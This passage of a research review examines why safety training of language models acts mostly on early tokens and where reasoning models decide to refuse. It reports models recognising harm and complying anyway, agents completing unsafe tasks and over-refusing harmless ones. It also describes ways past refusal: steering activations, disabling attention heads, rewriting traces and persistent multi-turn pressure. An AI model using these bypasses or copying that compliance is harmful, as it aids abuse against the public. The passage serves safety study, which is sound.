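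The gradient on turning back is 0.1 × 0.98 × 0.02. The factor 0.1 is the chance that the model reaches a harmful state, so the sampling explanation is already part of Young's formula. The product 0.98 × 0.02 is small because a model that has begun to comply nearly always continues. If the model turned back half the time, this product would reach its maximum of 0.25, but the gradient would still shrink in proportion to how often the model reached the state.

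The right-hand columns also show that harm information need not stay at the start. Once the opening has improved, most of the remaining variance comes from refusals that later turn harmful, and training would begin to correct those. So Young's argument does not imply that reinforcement learning can affect only the first tokens, though the toy model hardly learns to recover after complying.

The harm of a response may be settled for two different reasons. Sometimes nothing the model could write would help. If a response has already given complete instructions for a weapon, a later apology doesn't undo the harm. In other cases, a refusal would still help, but the model almost never writes one. Young's h_t doesn't distinguish these cases, because it averages only over continuations that the current model produces. A zero gradient is not a problem in the first case, but in the second it is a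 failure of training. Better practice states or a direct reward for recovery, which Young also proposes, could correct it.

### Base models already continue a refusal once it has begun

Young's theorem does not cover supervised fine-tuning on refusals, where every token has its own loss whether or not it affects harm. Lyu and colleagues offer an explanation that applies to supervised fine-tuning and to direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of preference training. They start from what they call autoregressive consistency, the tendency of a model to continue the text it has begun. Formally, the base model has this property on a dataset if, for every text x in it and every ε > 0, there is a position t_c such that

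p_base(x_{t+1} | x_{≤t}) > 1 − ε for all t > t_c.

In words, after a long enough opening, the base model is almost certain of each next token.

A model learns little from a token to which it already gives high probability. It computes a number called a logit for each possible token, and the softmax function converts these into probabilities. The usual fine-tuning loss is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct token, and its gradient with respect to that token's logit has size 1 − p. If "I" has probability 0.1 as the first word of a response and "fulfill" has probability 0.99 after "I cannot", the gradients have sizes 0.9 and 0.01, so training changes the first prediction much more.

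Lyu and colleagues bound the gradient that a late token contributes. If C limits how strongly the logits respond to changes in the model's parameters, this gradient is no larger than C√(2ε)/(1 − ε), which is about 0.14C when ε = 0.01. They also show that the late predictions stay close to the base model's over many training steps if the steps are small enough.

*ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) independently supports the link between confidence and gradient size. The paper measures each token's gradient during preference training of Llama 3 8B. A few tokens had large gradients and most had small ones, and less likely tokens tended to have larger gradients. The paper's examples come from general tasks, where the informative tokens are not always early. In one sorting problem, the unlikely token was the wrong answer at the end. Refusals are different because the decision usually comes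 first.

The theorem's bound is uninformative at the probabilities Lyu and colleagues measured for refusals. On 256 harmful instructions, the next-token probability leveled off at around 0.5. They point out that this is high for open-ended text, where many wordings are possible, and present the result as a softer version of their assumption. But at ε = 0.5 the bound is 2C, and the gradient of a single token can never exceed about 1.4C anyway.

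Later tokens still matter in total, even at a probability of 0.5. Qi and colleagues quote a refusal of 325 tokens. If each of the first five tokens had the full pull of 1, they would add up to 5, while the other 320 at an average of 0.5 would add up to 160. These totals are only a rough guide, because the pulls affect different words and partly cancel. Still, later tokens can teach a model a good deal about how to phrase a refusal, though less about whether to refuse, because the opening has already made that clear.

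A model can be consistent in the kind of response it gives even when its exact words are uncertain. It might give probability 0.5 to "fulfill" and spread the rest over "help", "assist" and similar words, yet be nearly certain that the refusal will continue. This consistency would also explain why whether a response is harmful is often determined early. In the toy case, the probabilities 0.98 and 0.01 describe a model that usually finishes the kind of response it has begun. The harmful passages inserted into refusals showed that this tendency also operates later in a response.

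Bach, Nguyen and colleagues propose a different mechanism in the AAAI version of their paper, *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*. They argue that gradients weaken at later positions because those tokens depend on a longer context, and that early tokens have more influence because they affect everything after them. This account is less convincing because in a transformer, the standard design for language models, a late token can draw directly on any earlier one, and the number of layers its gradient passes through does not grow with its position. The account also doesn't explain why training on mathematics can change predictions late in a response, as in the experiments described below.

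### Preference data often reveal the better response early

The data may add to the problem. In preference training, or when training a reward model to score responses, the signal comes from the difference between a preferred and a rejected response. If that difference is already plain in the opening, the model has little need to learn from the rest. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, tested this by cutting off the ends of the responses in preference datasets. (Their first author is not the Qi of the shallow alignment paper.)

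They trained reward models from Google's small Gemma-2b-it on the full responses and on shortened ones, then measured how often the models chose the better of two responses. The table gives the results for the safety part of the test.

| Preference dataset | Full responses | First half | First quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 82.2% | 80.7% | 80.3% |
| UltraFeedback | 74.2% | 76.3% | 67.6% |
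| RLHFlow | 67.3% | 66.2% | 60.8% |
| SHP, written by people | 79.1% | 80.5% | 75.9% |

Dropping the second half of each response made little difference to safety accuracy, and keeping only the first quarter lowered it by 2 to 7 percentage points. The result for SHP matters because language models wrote the responses in the other datasets, so without SHP the pattern could have been a quirk of machine-written text.

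Preference training of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave a similar result. The model's length-adjusted win rate on a general helpfulness test was 21.5% before training, 24.9% after training on full responses and 25.2% after training on the first half of each response. After training on the first quarter, it was 21.1%, so the benefit had disappeared.

These experiments show that training on the first half of a response is usually enough, but even a quarter of a 400-token response is 100 tokens, far more than the five or so that matter most in refusals. The later text may also be informative, since the two halves may contain much the same signal. Training on second halves alone would help test this.

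The result matters for Young's argument because developers often use a reward model in place of a true measure of harm. Young notes that a reward model may have its own harm horizon as an artifact of its training. If it scores responses mostly by their openings, a response that opens with an apology and later turns harmful will get nearly the same score as a real refusal. The gradient at the later tokens would then be weak, even though those tokens determine the real harm.

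### Shared weights can carry refusal to later positions

Training can change predictions at a position even when the gradient there is zero, because all positions share parameters. An update that makes a response more likely to start with "I cannot" can also change predictions at the five-hundredth token. Young's simplest result about KL divergence assumes that each position has its own parameters. In an appendix, Young allows for shared parameters and concludes that late predictions can change, but that these changes are incidental and unrelated to harm.

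The proof of that last point doesn't rule out that training on early refusals also teaches a model to stop halfway through a harmful answer. Past the horizon, h_t is constant by definition, so it has zero covariance with any change, including one that makes refusal more likely. Young does derive a testable prediction. After a harmful opening, an aligned model's predictions should differ from the base model's, but its chance of turning to a refusal should be about the same. Testing this requires running both models on the same harmful openings, which Qi and colleagues' prefill experiment did not do.

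Some evidence suggests that ordinary preference training can affect later tokens than the strongest version of the theory implies. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, started from three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose built-in refusals had been removed. They kept the standard DPO loss and the same data, but ordered the examples from easy to hard and trained in three stages. Across five kinds of attack, success rates were an average of 16.5 percentage points lower than with standard DPO. They also report that the effect of safety training extended beyond the first few tokens.

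This doesn't refute Young, because the method also replaced the reference model between stages. DPO penalizes movement away from the reference model, so updating that reference lets the trained model move further from where it began. DPO also trains directly on the tokens of harmful responses, so the model's lack of practice in harmful states matters less. But it lowers the probability of those tokens without showing the model how to turn back to a refusal. Even so, it is hard to maintain that later positions must stay near the base model when changing the data order and the reference model can move them.

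Lyu and colleagues' theorem has a similar limit. It requires the learning rate to shrink as the number of training steps grows, which caps how far the parameters can move in total. The conclusion that late predictions barely change therefore follows partly from the assumption that training moves the model only a little. The theorem also assumes that training succeeds at the early positions.

Finally, Young's result concerns the average gradient, which developers estimate from a limited number of responses. Simple methods give every token in a response the same reward, so tokens past the horizon contribute random updates that cancel out only on average. Over thousands of tokens, this noise could change a model's behavior, for better or worse.

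### Grading only the final answer may move the horizon later

When a grader reads only a reasoning model's final answer, Young's theorem still applies, but the horizon depends on when the reasoning trace determines that answer.

If the opening sentence of the trace already fixes the outcome, the thousands of tokens after it receive no useful signal. If the outcome stays open until the end of an 8,000-token trace, the token that came first in the toy case would sit at depth 8,000 and still account for 89% of the variance, so training would act strongly at that depth. The models of Ma and colleagues fit this account because their predictions changed most near their written decision, which largely settled the reply.

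Mathematics is a useful comparison because the opening of a solution seldom determines whether the final answer is correct. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning to produce correct answers. On competition problems, one version's predictions were almost the same as the base model's at more than 83% of token positions, and the other's at more than 98%. The average change was largest near the start, fell through the middle and rose slightly towards the end, but individual responses had large changes scattered throughout. A version trained by supervised fine-tuning had larger changes across the whole response.

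Scoring the final answer can therefore alter predictions deep in a response. The early peak also appears in mathematics, where the team attributes it to choices about how to approach the problem, so an early peak alone doesn't show that the outcome is settled. Refusal may still be decided earlier than a mathematical answer, since a model often has enough grounds to refuse a plainly harmful request before it starts reasoning. With an ambiguous request, the outcome could stay undecided for much longer.

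## Where in a reasoning trace is refusal decided?

Four studies of open reasoning models place the refusal decision at different points, from before the first word of the trace to just before the answer. The results differ mostly because the studies used different requests and measured different things. Differences between models explain only part of the disagreement, because all four studies include DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model that learned to reason by imitating a larger one.

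The outcome is settled at a given state if nearly every continuation from that state ends the same way, in refusal or in compliance. By Young's argument, a reward on the final answer acts mainly on positions before the outcome is settled.

### In a distilled model, the first sentence often settles the outcome

Yamaguchi and colleagues first checked whether the trace affects refusal. Four models each wrote five traces per prompt for 2,446 harmful or borderline prompts, then five answers per trace. An automatic grader scored the answers from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. The table compares the standard deviation of scores across all answers to a prompt with the standard deviation across answers that follow the same trace.

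| Model | Average score | Spread, same prompt | Spread, same trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.621 | 0.212 | 0.108 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.645 | 0.230 | 0.118 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.484 | 0.105 | 0.065 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.228 | 0.045 | 0.003 |

Fixing the trace reduced the spread in every model, but small samples account for some of this. If one answer in 25 complies and the trace makes no difference, the standard deviation is 0.196 over all 25 answers but averages only 0.08 within five groups of five. GPT-OSS-20B's fifteenfold drop is too large for small samples to explain. For the distilled models, individual prompts are more convincing evidence than the averages. On a request about identity theft, the distilled Llama model's five traces led to average scores of 0, 1, 0, 1 and 0, and the ten answers sampled after each trace all agreed with one another.

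To find where such traces diverge, the researchers sampled 32 prompts of this kind for each of two models. They cut the traces after each sentence and had the model write the rest ten times from each cut. In the distilled Llama model, the spread among these completions fell sharply near the start, often after one sentence. In GPT-OSS-20B, it narrowed gradually over the whole trace.

Very similar openings could lead to opposite outcomes. One prompt was a request for insulting comments about a classmate. When the distilled Llama model's trace began with "I need to come up with some comments", the average score over 15 continuations was 0.99. When it began with a statement that "the user is asking for help" with insulting comments, the average was 0.00. The same openings scored 0.93 and 0.00 in the distilled Qwen model, which had the same teacher, so both models may have learned from that teacher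 which openings lead to refusal.

However, the first sentence did not always determine the outcome. The paper lists 28 openings for six prompts, and only 16 gave the distilled Llama model an average score within 0.1 of either extreme. The other 12 had intermediate averages, including one of 0.32.

The contrast with GPT-OSS-20B is also hard to interpret because the two models were given different requests. For each model, the researchers chose prompts on which its own traces had different outcomes. The published examples for the distilled model include identity theft and a fake news story meant to cause panic. Those for GPT-OSS-20B include a social media post against surrogacy and a question about phrases that might unintentionally trigger thoughts of self-harm. GPT-OSS-20B may take longer to settle partly because its requests were more ambiguous. Yamaguchi and colleagues suggest that distillation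 copies the form of deliberation without its full function, but they acknowledge that the models also differ in size.

### The first token's activations predict most outcomes

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, instead trained a linear probe on the models' activations at the first token of the trace to predict whether the final answer would be a refusal. The main models were Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B, and the probe data came from 2,500 harmful and 6,750 harmless prompts.

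The probe reached an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.84 to 0.95 across the models. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a randomly chosen refusal a higher refusal score than a randomly chosen compliant response, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probe's balanced accuracy, which averages its accuracy on refusals and on compliant responses, was 76% to 88%. A similar classifier that saw only the first word did little better than chance, so the information was in the activations. This information was weak through most of the prompt and strengthened sharply near the end.

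A probe can have a high AUROC even when the outcome is not yet settled for some prompts. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model always refuses 30% of prompts, always complies with 30%, and is equally likely to do either on the remaining 40%. A probe that separates these three groups perfectly, but predicts outcomes within the last group no better than chance, gets an AUROC of 0.92 and a balanced accuracy of 80%. Both figures are within the ranges that Ri and colleagues report, so the trace could still decide the outcome of many prompts.

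Their second experiment tested how firmly a partial trace points to one answer. They cut each trace at 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length and drew eight final answers from each piece. If a share q of the answers are refusals, the quantity

4q(1 − q)

is 0 when all the answers agree and 1 when they split evenly. The average was already below 0.2 after 20% of the trace in all four models, compared with 0.875 for coin flips. Ri and colleagues conclude that the outcome rarely changes after that point.

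This measure doesn't fully support that conclusion. A trace could point consistently to refusal 20% of the way through and consistently to compliance at the end, and score zero both times. Yamaguchi and colleagues avoided this problem by having the model finish its reasoning before it answered. The average also covers all prompts, including many that the model would always treat the same way.

A third experiment gives better evidence that later reasoning often has little effect. Three language models labeled each sentence in the traces for 500 prompts as leaning toward refusal, leaning toward compliance, or neutral. Between 15% and 34% of traces contained at least one swing between refusal and compliance. Ri and colleagues sampled 100 answers from just before each swing and 100 from just after it. Depending on the model, 71% to 92% of swings had no statistically significant effect on the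 answers. About three quarters of all swings came when at least 95% of the answers already agreed.

About 8% of swings in Qwen3-8B and almost 30% in GPT-OSS-20B affected the answers, usually moving them in the direction the text suggested. GPT-OSS-20B changed direction least often, but its changes were the most likely to affect the answers, which fits the gradual pattern that Yamaguchi and colleagues found.

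*Can We Predict Alignment Before Models Finish Thinking?* (Chan, Yong and Bach, 2025) tested early prediction more directly, by training probes on the activations of several distilled models. Activations after 20 sentences could predict the safety of an answer given up to 50 sentences later. On harmful requests, with traces of about 500 tokens from one 7-billion-parameter model, the probe had an F1 score of 69 out of 100. (F1 combines the share of predicted refusals that were real with the share of real refusals found.) GPT-4.1-nano scored 52 when given the text of the traces, and guessing scored 27. In some of these traces, the model wrote that a request was illegal and then gave a harmful answer anyway.

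Early prediction also works for some decisions unrelated to refusal. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could sometimes predict whether a model would call a software tool before the model wrote any reasoning. But reasoning models don't always settle their decisions early. In *Why2Speak* (2026), which studied a model that chooses whether to act or abstain, a probe did about as well as a text-only baseline for the first three quarters of the trace, with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.68, and reached 0.98 only at the end.

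### A refusal signal that drops just before the answer

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, found a change late in the reasoning trace. They trained a probe on activations at the last token before the answer to distinguish refusals of harmful requests from answers to harmless ones. They then applied the probe to every earlier position and called its output the refusal score.

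In several models that often complied with harmful requests, including the distilled Llama and Qwen models, the refusal score rose gradually and stayed high for much of the trace. It then fell steeply over the last few tokens, the fixed markers that close the trace. Yin and colleagues call this drop the refusal cliff. Better-aligned models, such as Phi and Qwen3-Thinking, showed little or no cliff. Cutting the reasoning short and forcing an answer made the cliff smaller and refusals more common.

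The closing markers are nearly the same in every trace, so the drop must depend on information from earlier tokens. In a transformer, components called attention heads carry this information forward. Yin and colleagues passed each head's output through the probe separately and found a small set of heads, mostly in the deeper layers, that lowered the refusal score. Disabling 3% of the heads brought attack success below 10%.

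This is causal evidence that the heads suppress refusal, but weaker evidence that they do so only at the end, because the formula for disabling a head changes its output at every position. Yin and colleagues also warn that disabling heads may damage other abilities, and that disabling many can make the model's text collapse.

They then used the cliff to choose training data. For each of about 40,000 safety examples, they computed the difference between the high score during the trace and the final score. They fine-tuned on the 700 examples with the largest differences, about 1.7% of the data. The table compares this method, which they call Cliff-as-a-Judge, with other ways of choosing examples. Each cell gives the result for the distilled Llama model first, then the distilled Qwen model.

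| Choice of examples | Number | JailbreakBench, attack success (%) | WildJailbreak, attack success (%) | MMLU-Pro, accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no safety fine-tuning | 0 | 32.0 / 31.2 | 19.0 / 38.0 | 42.7 / 45.4 |
| all examples | about 40,000 | 2.5 / 1.0 | 2.0 / 1.0 | 40.7 / 42.9 |
| keyword rule | 21,566 | 1.0 / 2.5 | 5.2 / 2.4 | 40.8 / 43.4 |
| language model as judge | 5,616 | 4.0 / 1.5 | 6.5 / 1.8 | 40.8 / 43.7 |
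| largest cliff | 700 | 5.0 / 3.0 | 6.0 / 6.0 | 41.7 / 44.7 |

Training on the 700 examples gave most of the safety benefit of the full dataset and reduced accuracy less on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning. But the comparison did not test for over-refusal or include a random sample of 700 examples, so it is unclear how much the selection contributed. The results also do not show that the end of the trace was the part that needed repair, since fine-tuning on whole responses also changes how they begin.

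### Refusal depends on both the activations and the written trace

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, tried to separate the effect of the written trace from that of the model's internal state. They used only the distilled Llama model and 100 harmful requests that it normally refused. They computed a refusal direction from the model's average activations on refused harmful requests and on harmless ones. They then steered the model by shifting its activations away from refusal, and varied what happened to the trace.

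| Steering during the answer | Reasoning trace | Compliance |
|---|---|---|
| no | original | 0% |
| yes | original, kept fixed | 39% or 43% |
| yes | removed | 70% |
| yes | rewritten under steering | 94% |
| no | rewritten under steering | 48% |

The two figures in the second row come from refusal directions measured at the end of the request and at the end of the trace. Steering with either direction usually failed when the original trace was kept. The rewritten trace led to compliance with 48% of the requests even without steering during the answer.

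Steering and the rewritten trace seem to reinforce each other. Together they succeeded on 94% of requests. If they acted independently, with success rates of 39% for steering and 48% for the rewritten trace, the combined rate would be about 68%.

The researchers did not test removing the trace without steering, so removal alone could account for some of the 70% in the third row. That seems unlikely, because Yin and colleagues saw more refusals when they shortened traces. The automatic classifier that judged refusals is another source of error because it agreed with human labels on only 86% of 50 test responses.

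Similar patterns appear in larger models. When Yamaguchi and colleagues removed a refusal direction from their four models, all four complied with harmful requests more often, but the effect was less reliable than in earlier work on chat models. *A Case Study of How Intuition and Reasoning Interact in Language Models* describes refusal in GPT-OSS-120B as an interaction between an early signal of harmfulness, the written reasoning and a mechanism that affects how much that reasoning influences the model's response.

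### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Requests behind the main result | What the researchers measured | Where refusal appeared to be decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yamaguchi and colleagues | 32 per model on which its traces disagreed | outcomes after rewriting the rest of the trace | first sentence in a distilled model, gradually in GPT-OSS-20B |
| Ri and colleagues | thousands, harmful and harmless | prediction from activations, and answers from cut traces | mostly before or early in the trace |
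| Yin and colleagues | harmful requests | one probe applied at every position | just before the answer |
| Yang and colleagues | 100 that the model always refused | outcomes after changing activations, trace or both | in activations and trace together |

The first two studies can both be right because they describe different prompts. Most requests in a large test set are probably easy for a given model to classify, so their outcomes are predictable from the start. Yamaguchi and colleagues deliberately left these out and kept the cases in which the trace determined the outcome. Even in those cases, the distilled model's outcome was usually set early in the trace, so its results fit the claim that little changes after the first 20%.

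The late cliff is harder to reconcile with an early decision. One likely explanation is that the probe used by Yin and colleagues detects recognition of harm in the middle of a trace and an intention to refuse only at the end. In its training data, every refusal followed a harmful request and every answer followed a harmless one, so the data gave the probe no basis for distinguishing recognizing harm from refusing. It was also trained only on the final position, where a model about to comply should score low. The cliff may therefore mark where the probe starts to reflect the coming answer, even if the outcome was settled much earlier.

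*What the model knows but does not say* (2026) reports signs of concern while a medical language model was reading 11 of the 14 unsafe requests it later refused. The same signs appeared for six unsafe requests that it answered. Signs of refusal clearly separated the two groups only once the model began to respond. The sample is small, but it shows that a model can detect danger and still comply. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2026) describes the same failure in reasoning models, which first recognize a request as harmful and then override that judgment in later steps.

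This reading also explains an apparent conflict between the two probe studies. Ri and colleagues found that the activations of refusing and complying traces differed greatly at the first token, little in the middle and greatly again at the end. They saw this pattern in nine models, including the distilled Llama model. If a model recognizes harm throughout both kinds of trace, the activations should be similar in the middle, and the refusal score should be high in both. The activations would then differ at the end, where Yin and colleagues found that the score falls for models that comply.

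The gradual pattern in GPT-OSS-20B and its larger share of meaningful swings suggest that reasoning influences refusal more in this model than in the other, perhaps because of its deliberative alignment. Separating the effect of training from that of the prompts would require testing both models on the same ambiguous requests.

### Has shallow alignment moved to the start of the trace?

The evidence suggests that refusal is partly decided at the start of the trace. In the distilled Llama model, the opening sentence of the trace often plays the same role as "I cannot" in a chat model. Across a wider range of models, the outcome is usually predictable at the first token of the trace, and most later changes of direction in the text have no measurable effect on it.

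But the shallow safety alignment claim is about what safety training changes, and none of the four studies compared a model's predictions at each depth before and after that training. The distilled models may depend on their openings because they imitated a teacher's traces, rather than because of where refusal training acts. GPT-OSS-20B did have safety training, and its outcomes on contested requests settled more slowly.

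Later text can still change the outcome after an early decision. When Yang and colleagues replaced the whole trace, they reversed the outcome for almost half of the requests. In normal use, the later part of a trace may seem unimportant only because it rarely conflicts with the opening.

### Which states need training

If the first sentence of a trace determines whether the model refuses, the most useful training states are a few dozen tokens in, just after an opening that leans toward compliance. These states take little compute to produce because they don't require long traces. Training would need to cover many openings, since small changes in wording had large effects. It would also need to show the model how to move from a compliant opening to a refusal.

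The results of Ri and colleagues suggest that refusal depends more on the model's state at the end of the prompt than on the reasoning that follows. Ordinary refusal data already cover that state if the prompts are similar, so the remaining failures would mostly be requests that the model initially misjudges. Training on harder prompts would help with these, as would training on traces in which a later sentence corrects an early mistake. Long traces that only continue a correct first judgment would teach the model little.

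If refusal fails at the end of the trace, training has to include the start of the final answer after a full trace. The reasoning in those traces also has to vary. If it always supported refusal, the model would not learn to refuse after reasoning that supported compliance.

The trace replacement experiment tested almost exactly that case. The distilled Llama model was given a trace written under steering, then answered without steering. It still refused about half of the requests, although it had no documented safety training for this situation. So refusal carries over to some deep states without direct practice, but not reliably. Of the states considered here, the case for extra training is strongest for those that follow a bad opening or a compliant trace, because experiments show that changing the text at these points changes the outcome.

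## Do models refuse less as contexts and reasoning grow longer?

Models often refuse less in long conversations and after long reasoning traces, but length explains only part of the change. In most recent models, long documents barely weaken refusal of explicit requests, while a persistent user weakens it a great deal. Reasoning traces can make a model safer or less safe. Harmless training on mathematics and code may also weaken refusal at every depth, which makes the effect of length harder to isolate.

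### How long are the safety examples?

Developers publish more about the number and quality of their safety examples than about how long those examples are. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reports that quality mattered more than quantity, and that its 8-billion-parameter model needed a larger share of safety data than its 70-billion-parameter model.

Public safety datasets for reasoning models vary widely in how much reasoning they contain. Every trace in DirectRefusal is a single sentence. In *SafeChain*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of 40,000 examples with full reasoning traces, about 18,000 of them for harmful instructions. Harmless reasoning data can be much longer than a refusal. In *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on 10,000 reasoning examples that averaged 2,408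 tokens and reached 25,127. The average example is about 48 times as long as a 50-token refusal.

Longer safety examples don't necessarily work better. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned two distilled DeepSeek models on the same 40,000 instructions, paired with either full reasoning traces or ordinary chat answers from GPT-3.5. The table shows the share of safe responses on two sets of harmful requests and the accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a coding test.

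| Model | Safety data | StrongREJECT, safe | WildJailbreak, safe | Coding accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | none | 36.4% | 49.6% | 39.3% |
| 7B | chat answers | 95.2% | 96.8% | 14.5% |
| 7B | full traces | 53.4% | 61.2% | 39.6% |
| 8B | none | 46.6% | 48.8% | 40.4% |
| 8B | chat answers | 98.1% | 97.2% | 17.4% |
| 8B | full traces | 62.3% | 62.8% | 40.5% |

If missing examples at deep positions were the main problem, the full traces should have helped more than the chat answers. But the chat answers came from GPT-3.5, which refuses strictly, while the traces came from a distilled model that is itself not very safe. The chat answers may also have taught the fine-tuned models to reason less, which would explain the loss in coding.

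### Long documents have a modest effect on explicit requests

A response to a long document still starts at depth 0, so tests with long documents show only whether refusal carries over from short prompts to long ones.

*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (Fu, Shahgir and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on explicit harmful requests placed inside text from books. On average, 100% of responses were safe with no added text, 96% with 16,000 tokens and 95% with 64,000. Gemini 3 Flash fell to 55% and accounts for more than half of the average drop. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stayed at 100%.

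These figures probably overstate how often the models refused. Any response below the top harmfulness score counted as safe, which could include partly harmful answers and responses from models that had overlooked the request. When the researchers used harmless requests instead, GPT-OSS-20B found and answered 95% of them with no added text but only 75% at 64,000 tokens.

An older benchmark, *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), shows much larger drops. It paired 1,543 risky instructions with related documents that averaged 5,424 words. All 16 models were less safe with the document than without it. The share of safe responses fell from 89.9% to 77.7% for Claude 3.5 Haiku, from 73.7% to 40.4% for GPT-4o, and from 74.2% to 13.4% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

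The scoring exaggerates these drops. The long version required two safe answers, one with the instruction before the document and one with it after, while the short version required only one. If a model is safe with probability p in each position, the share of cases in which both answers are safe could be as low as 2p − 1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored below its minimum of 48.4%, so the document must have made it less safe. By the same calculation, ten of the 16 models really did become less safe. In the other six, including GPT-4o mini, the scoring rule alone could account for the drop.

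Lu and colleagues also separated the effects of length and content. Four models were less safe when the document was relevant to the harmful instruction than when it was irrelevant or consisted of random words. As the relevant text grew longer, the Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe. The safety of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini dropped sharply with the first 500 words and then changed little, so the presence of relevant harmful material mattered more for these two models than its length.

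Refusal can change for reasons unrelated to safety when prompts are even longer. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested AI agents on harmful tasks with up to 200,000 tokens of padding. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%, while GPT-5's stayed high. Grok 4 Fast's started at about 80% and fell sharply, to about 10% according to the abstract or to half its initial level according to the results section. But Grok 4 Fast also stopped completing harmless tasks at this length, and GPT-4.1-nano's score on them fell from 80% to 40%. Some of the changes in refusal may therefore reflect a general drop in performance.

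Training on long prompts appears to help. For Llama 3, Meta added training examples in which the prompt showed many unsafe responses but the model still responded safely. Meta reports that this effectively neutralized the influence of such prompts, even those with 256 unsafe responses, with little or no effect on over-refusal. Open models also declined harmful requests more reliably after training on the long-context safety examples in a separate dataset, also called *LongSafety* (2024). Both results suggest that training can extend refusal to new kinds of prompt if it covers them, but neither tests refusal late in a long response.

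### Persistent users weaken refusal more than long documents

In long conversations, a user can keep pressing after a refusal. In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) had a second copy of each model play a persistent user with a fixed harmful goal. Llama Guard, Meta's safety classifier, classified every reply as safe or unsafe. The table gives the share of safe replies at three points in the conversation.

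| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | medical advice | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | medical advice | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | medical advice | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Safety fell by 39 to 57 percentage points between the first and sixth replies, but by only 16 to 23 points over the next 45 replies. If length were the main cause, we would expect a more gradual decline.

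Later user messages were less openly harmful, but the replies did not become safer again. Salmani and Lewis suggest that the model's earlier concessions, which remain in the prompt, encourage further ones. This fits models' tendency to continue what they have begun. But a message that looks harmless can still serve a harmful goal, and the study used only two initial requests. It also did not compare these conversations with equally long, friendly ones that turn harmful only at the end, which would help isolate the effect of length.

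*TAF-MED* (2026) reports tests on 4,000 medical conversations in which users said they intended to treat themselves. The share of unsafe replies rose from 26.4% on the first turn to 63.0% on the second, then fell to 53.1% on the third. Among conversations that began safely, 79.9% turned unsafe when the user's second message compared their situation with other people's, but only 21.5% did when it asked about pharmacies or obtaining drugs.

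Agents can also fail late in a run. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark of long tasks with software tools, includes an analysis of 16 runs in which an agent completed an unsafe task. None failed in the first four turns, half had failed by turn 11, and the last failed at turn 19. This doesn't mean that refusal weakened over time, since an agent may need several steps to complete a harmful task. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 4% of the benchmark's unsafe tasks and Mistral Large 3 completed 58%, although Mistral Large 3 refused more harmless tasks (33%, compared with 17% for Claude Opus 4.6).

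### Shortening the trace improves safety, but so can lengthening it

Experiments that change the length of the trace test depth more directly than long documents or conversations do. Jiang and colleagues compared four conditions in six distilled DeepSeek models: normal reasoning, no trace, a very short trace, and forced longer reasoning. To force longer reasoning, the software stopped the model from ending its trace, sometimes adding "Wait", until it had stopped it ten times or the trace had reached 10,000 tokens. The table gives the share of safe responses on StrongREJECT.

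| Model | Usual trace | No trace | Very short trace | Extended trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 19.2% | 95.2% | 71.2% | 31.0% |
| 7B | 36.4% | 99.7% | 94.2% | 42.2% |
| 8B | 46.6% | 99.7% | 98.1% | 61.3% |
| 14B | 42.8% | 99.7% | 99.4% | 73.2% |
| 32B | 50.5% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 76.4% |
| 70B | 55.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% | 86.9% |

Removing the reasoning trace had a very large effect. Without a trace, the answer starts close to the prompt, where short refusal examples give the best coverage. The result also fits the finding that cutting reasoning short reduces the refusal cliff.

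Part of the improvement may come from the scoring. Jiang and colleagues judged the trace and the answer together, so a model could fail for harmful reasoning even if it then refused. In a separate analysis of StrongREJECT, 22.4% of responses had an unsafe trace and a safe answer. But 36.5% had an unsafe answer, so the scoring alone cannot explain how several models reached 99.7%.

The results for extended traces are harder to explain if safety simply declines with depth. These traces pushed the answer deeper into the response, yet every model became safer than with its usual trace, by 6 to 32 percentage points. On WildJailbreak, the improvement was smaller, at 2 to 12 points. Jiang and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning gave the models more chances to reconsider. But "Wait" is also a cue to reconsider, so the experiment changed the trace's content as well as its length.

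Jiang and colleagues also found that unsafe responses tended to be longer than safe ones. This is weak evidence that length makes responses unsafe, because a refusal is usually short and a harmful answer usually needs more words.

### More reasoning can help a model recognize harm

Fu and colleagues review studies that found harmless reasoning can dilute the refusal signal, but their own experiments show that reasoning can also strengthen refusal. They tested GPT-OSS-20B at three levels of reasoning effort on 16,000-token prompts, where the model had to infer the harmful purpose from the text.

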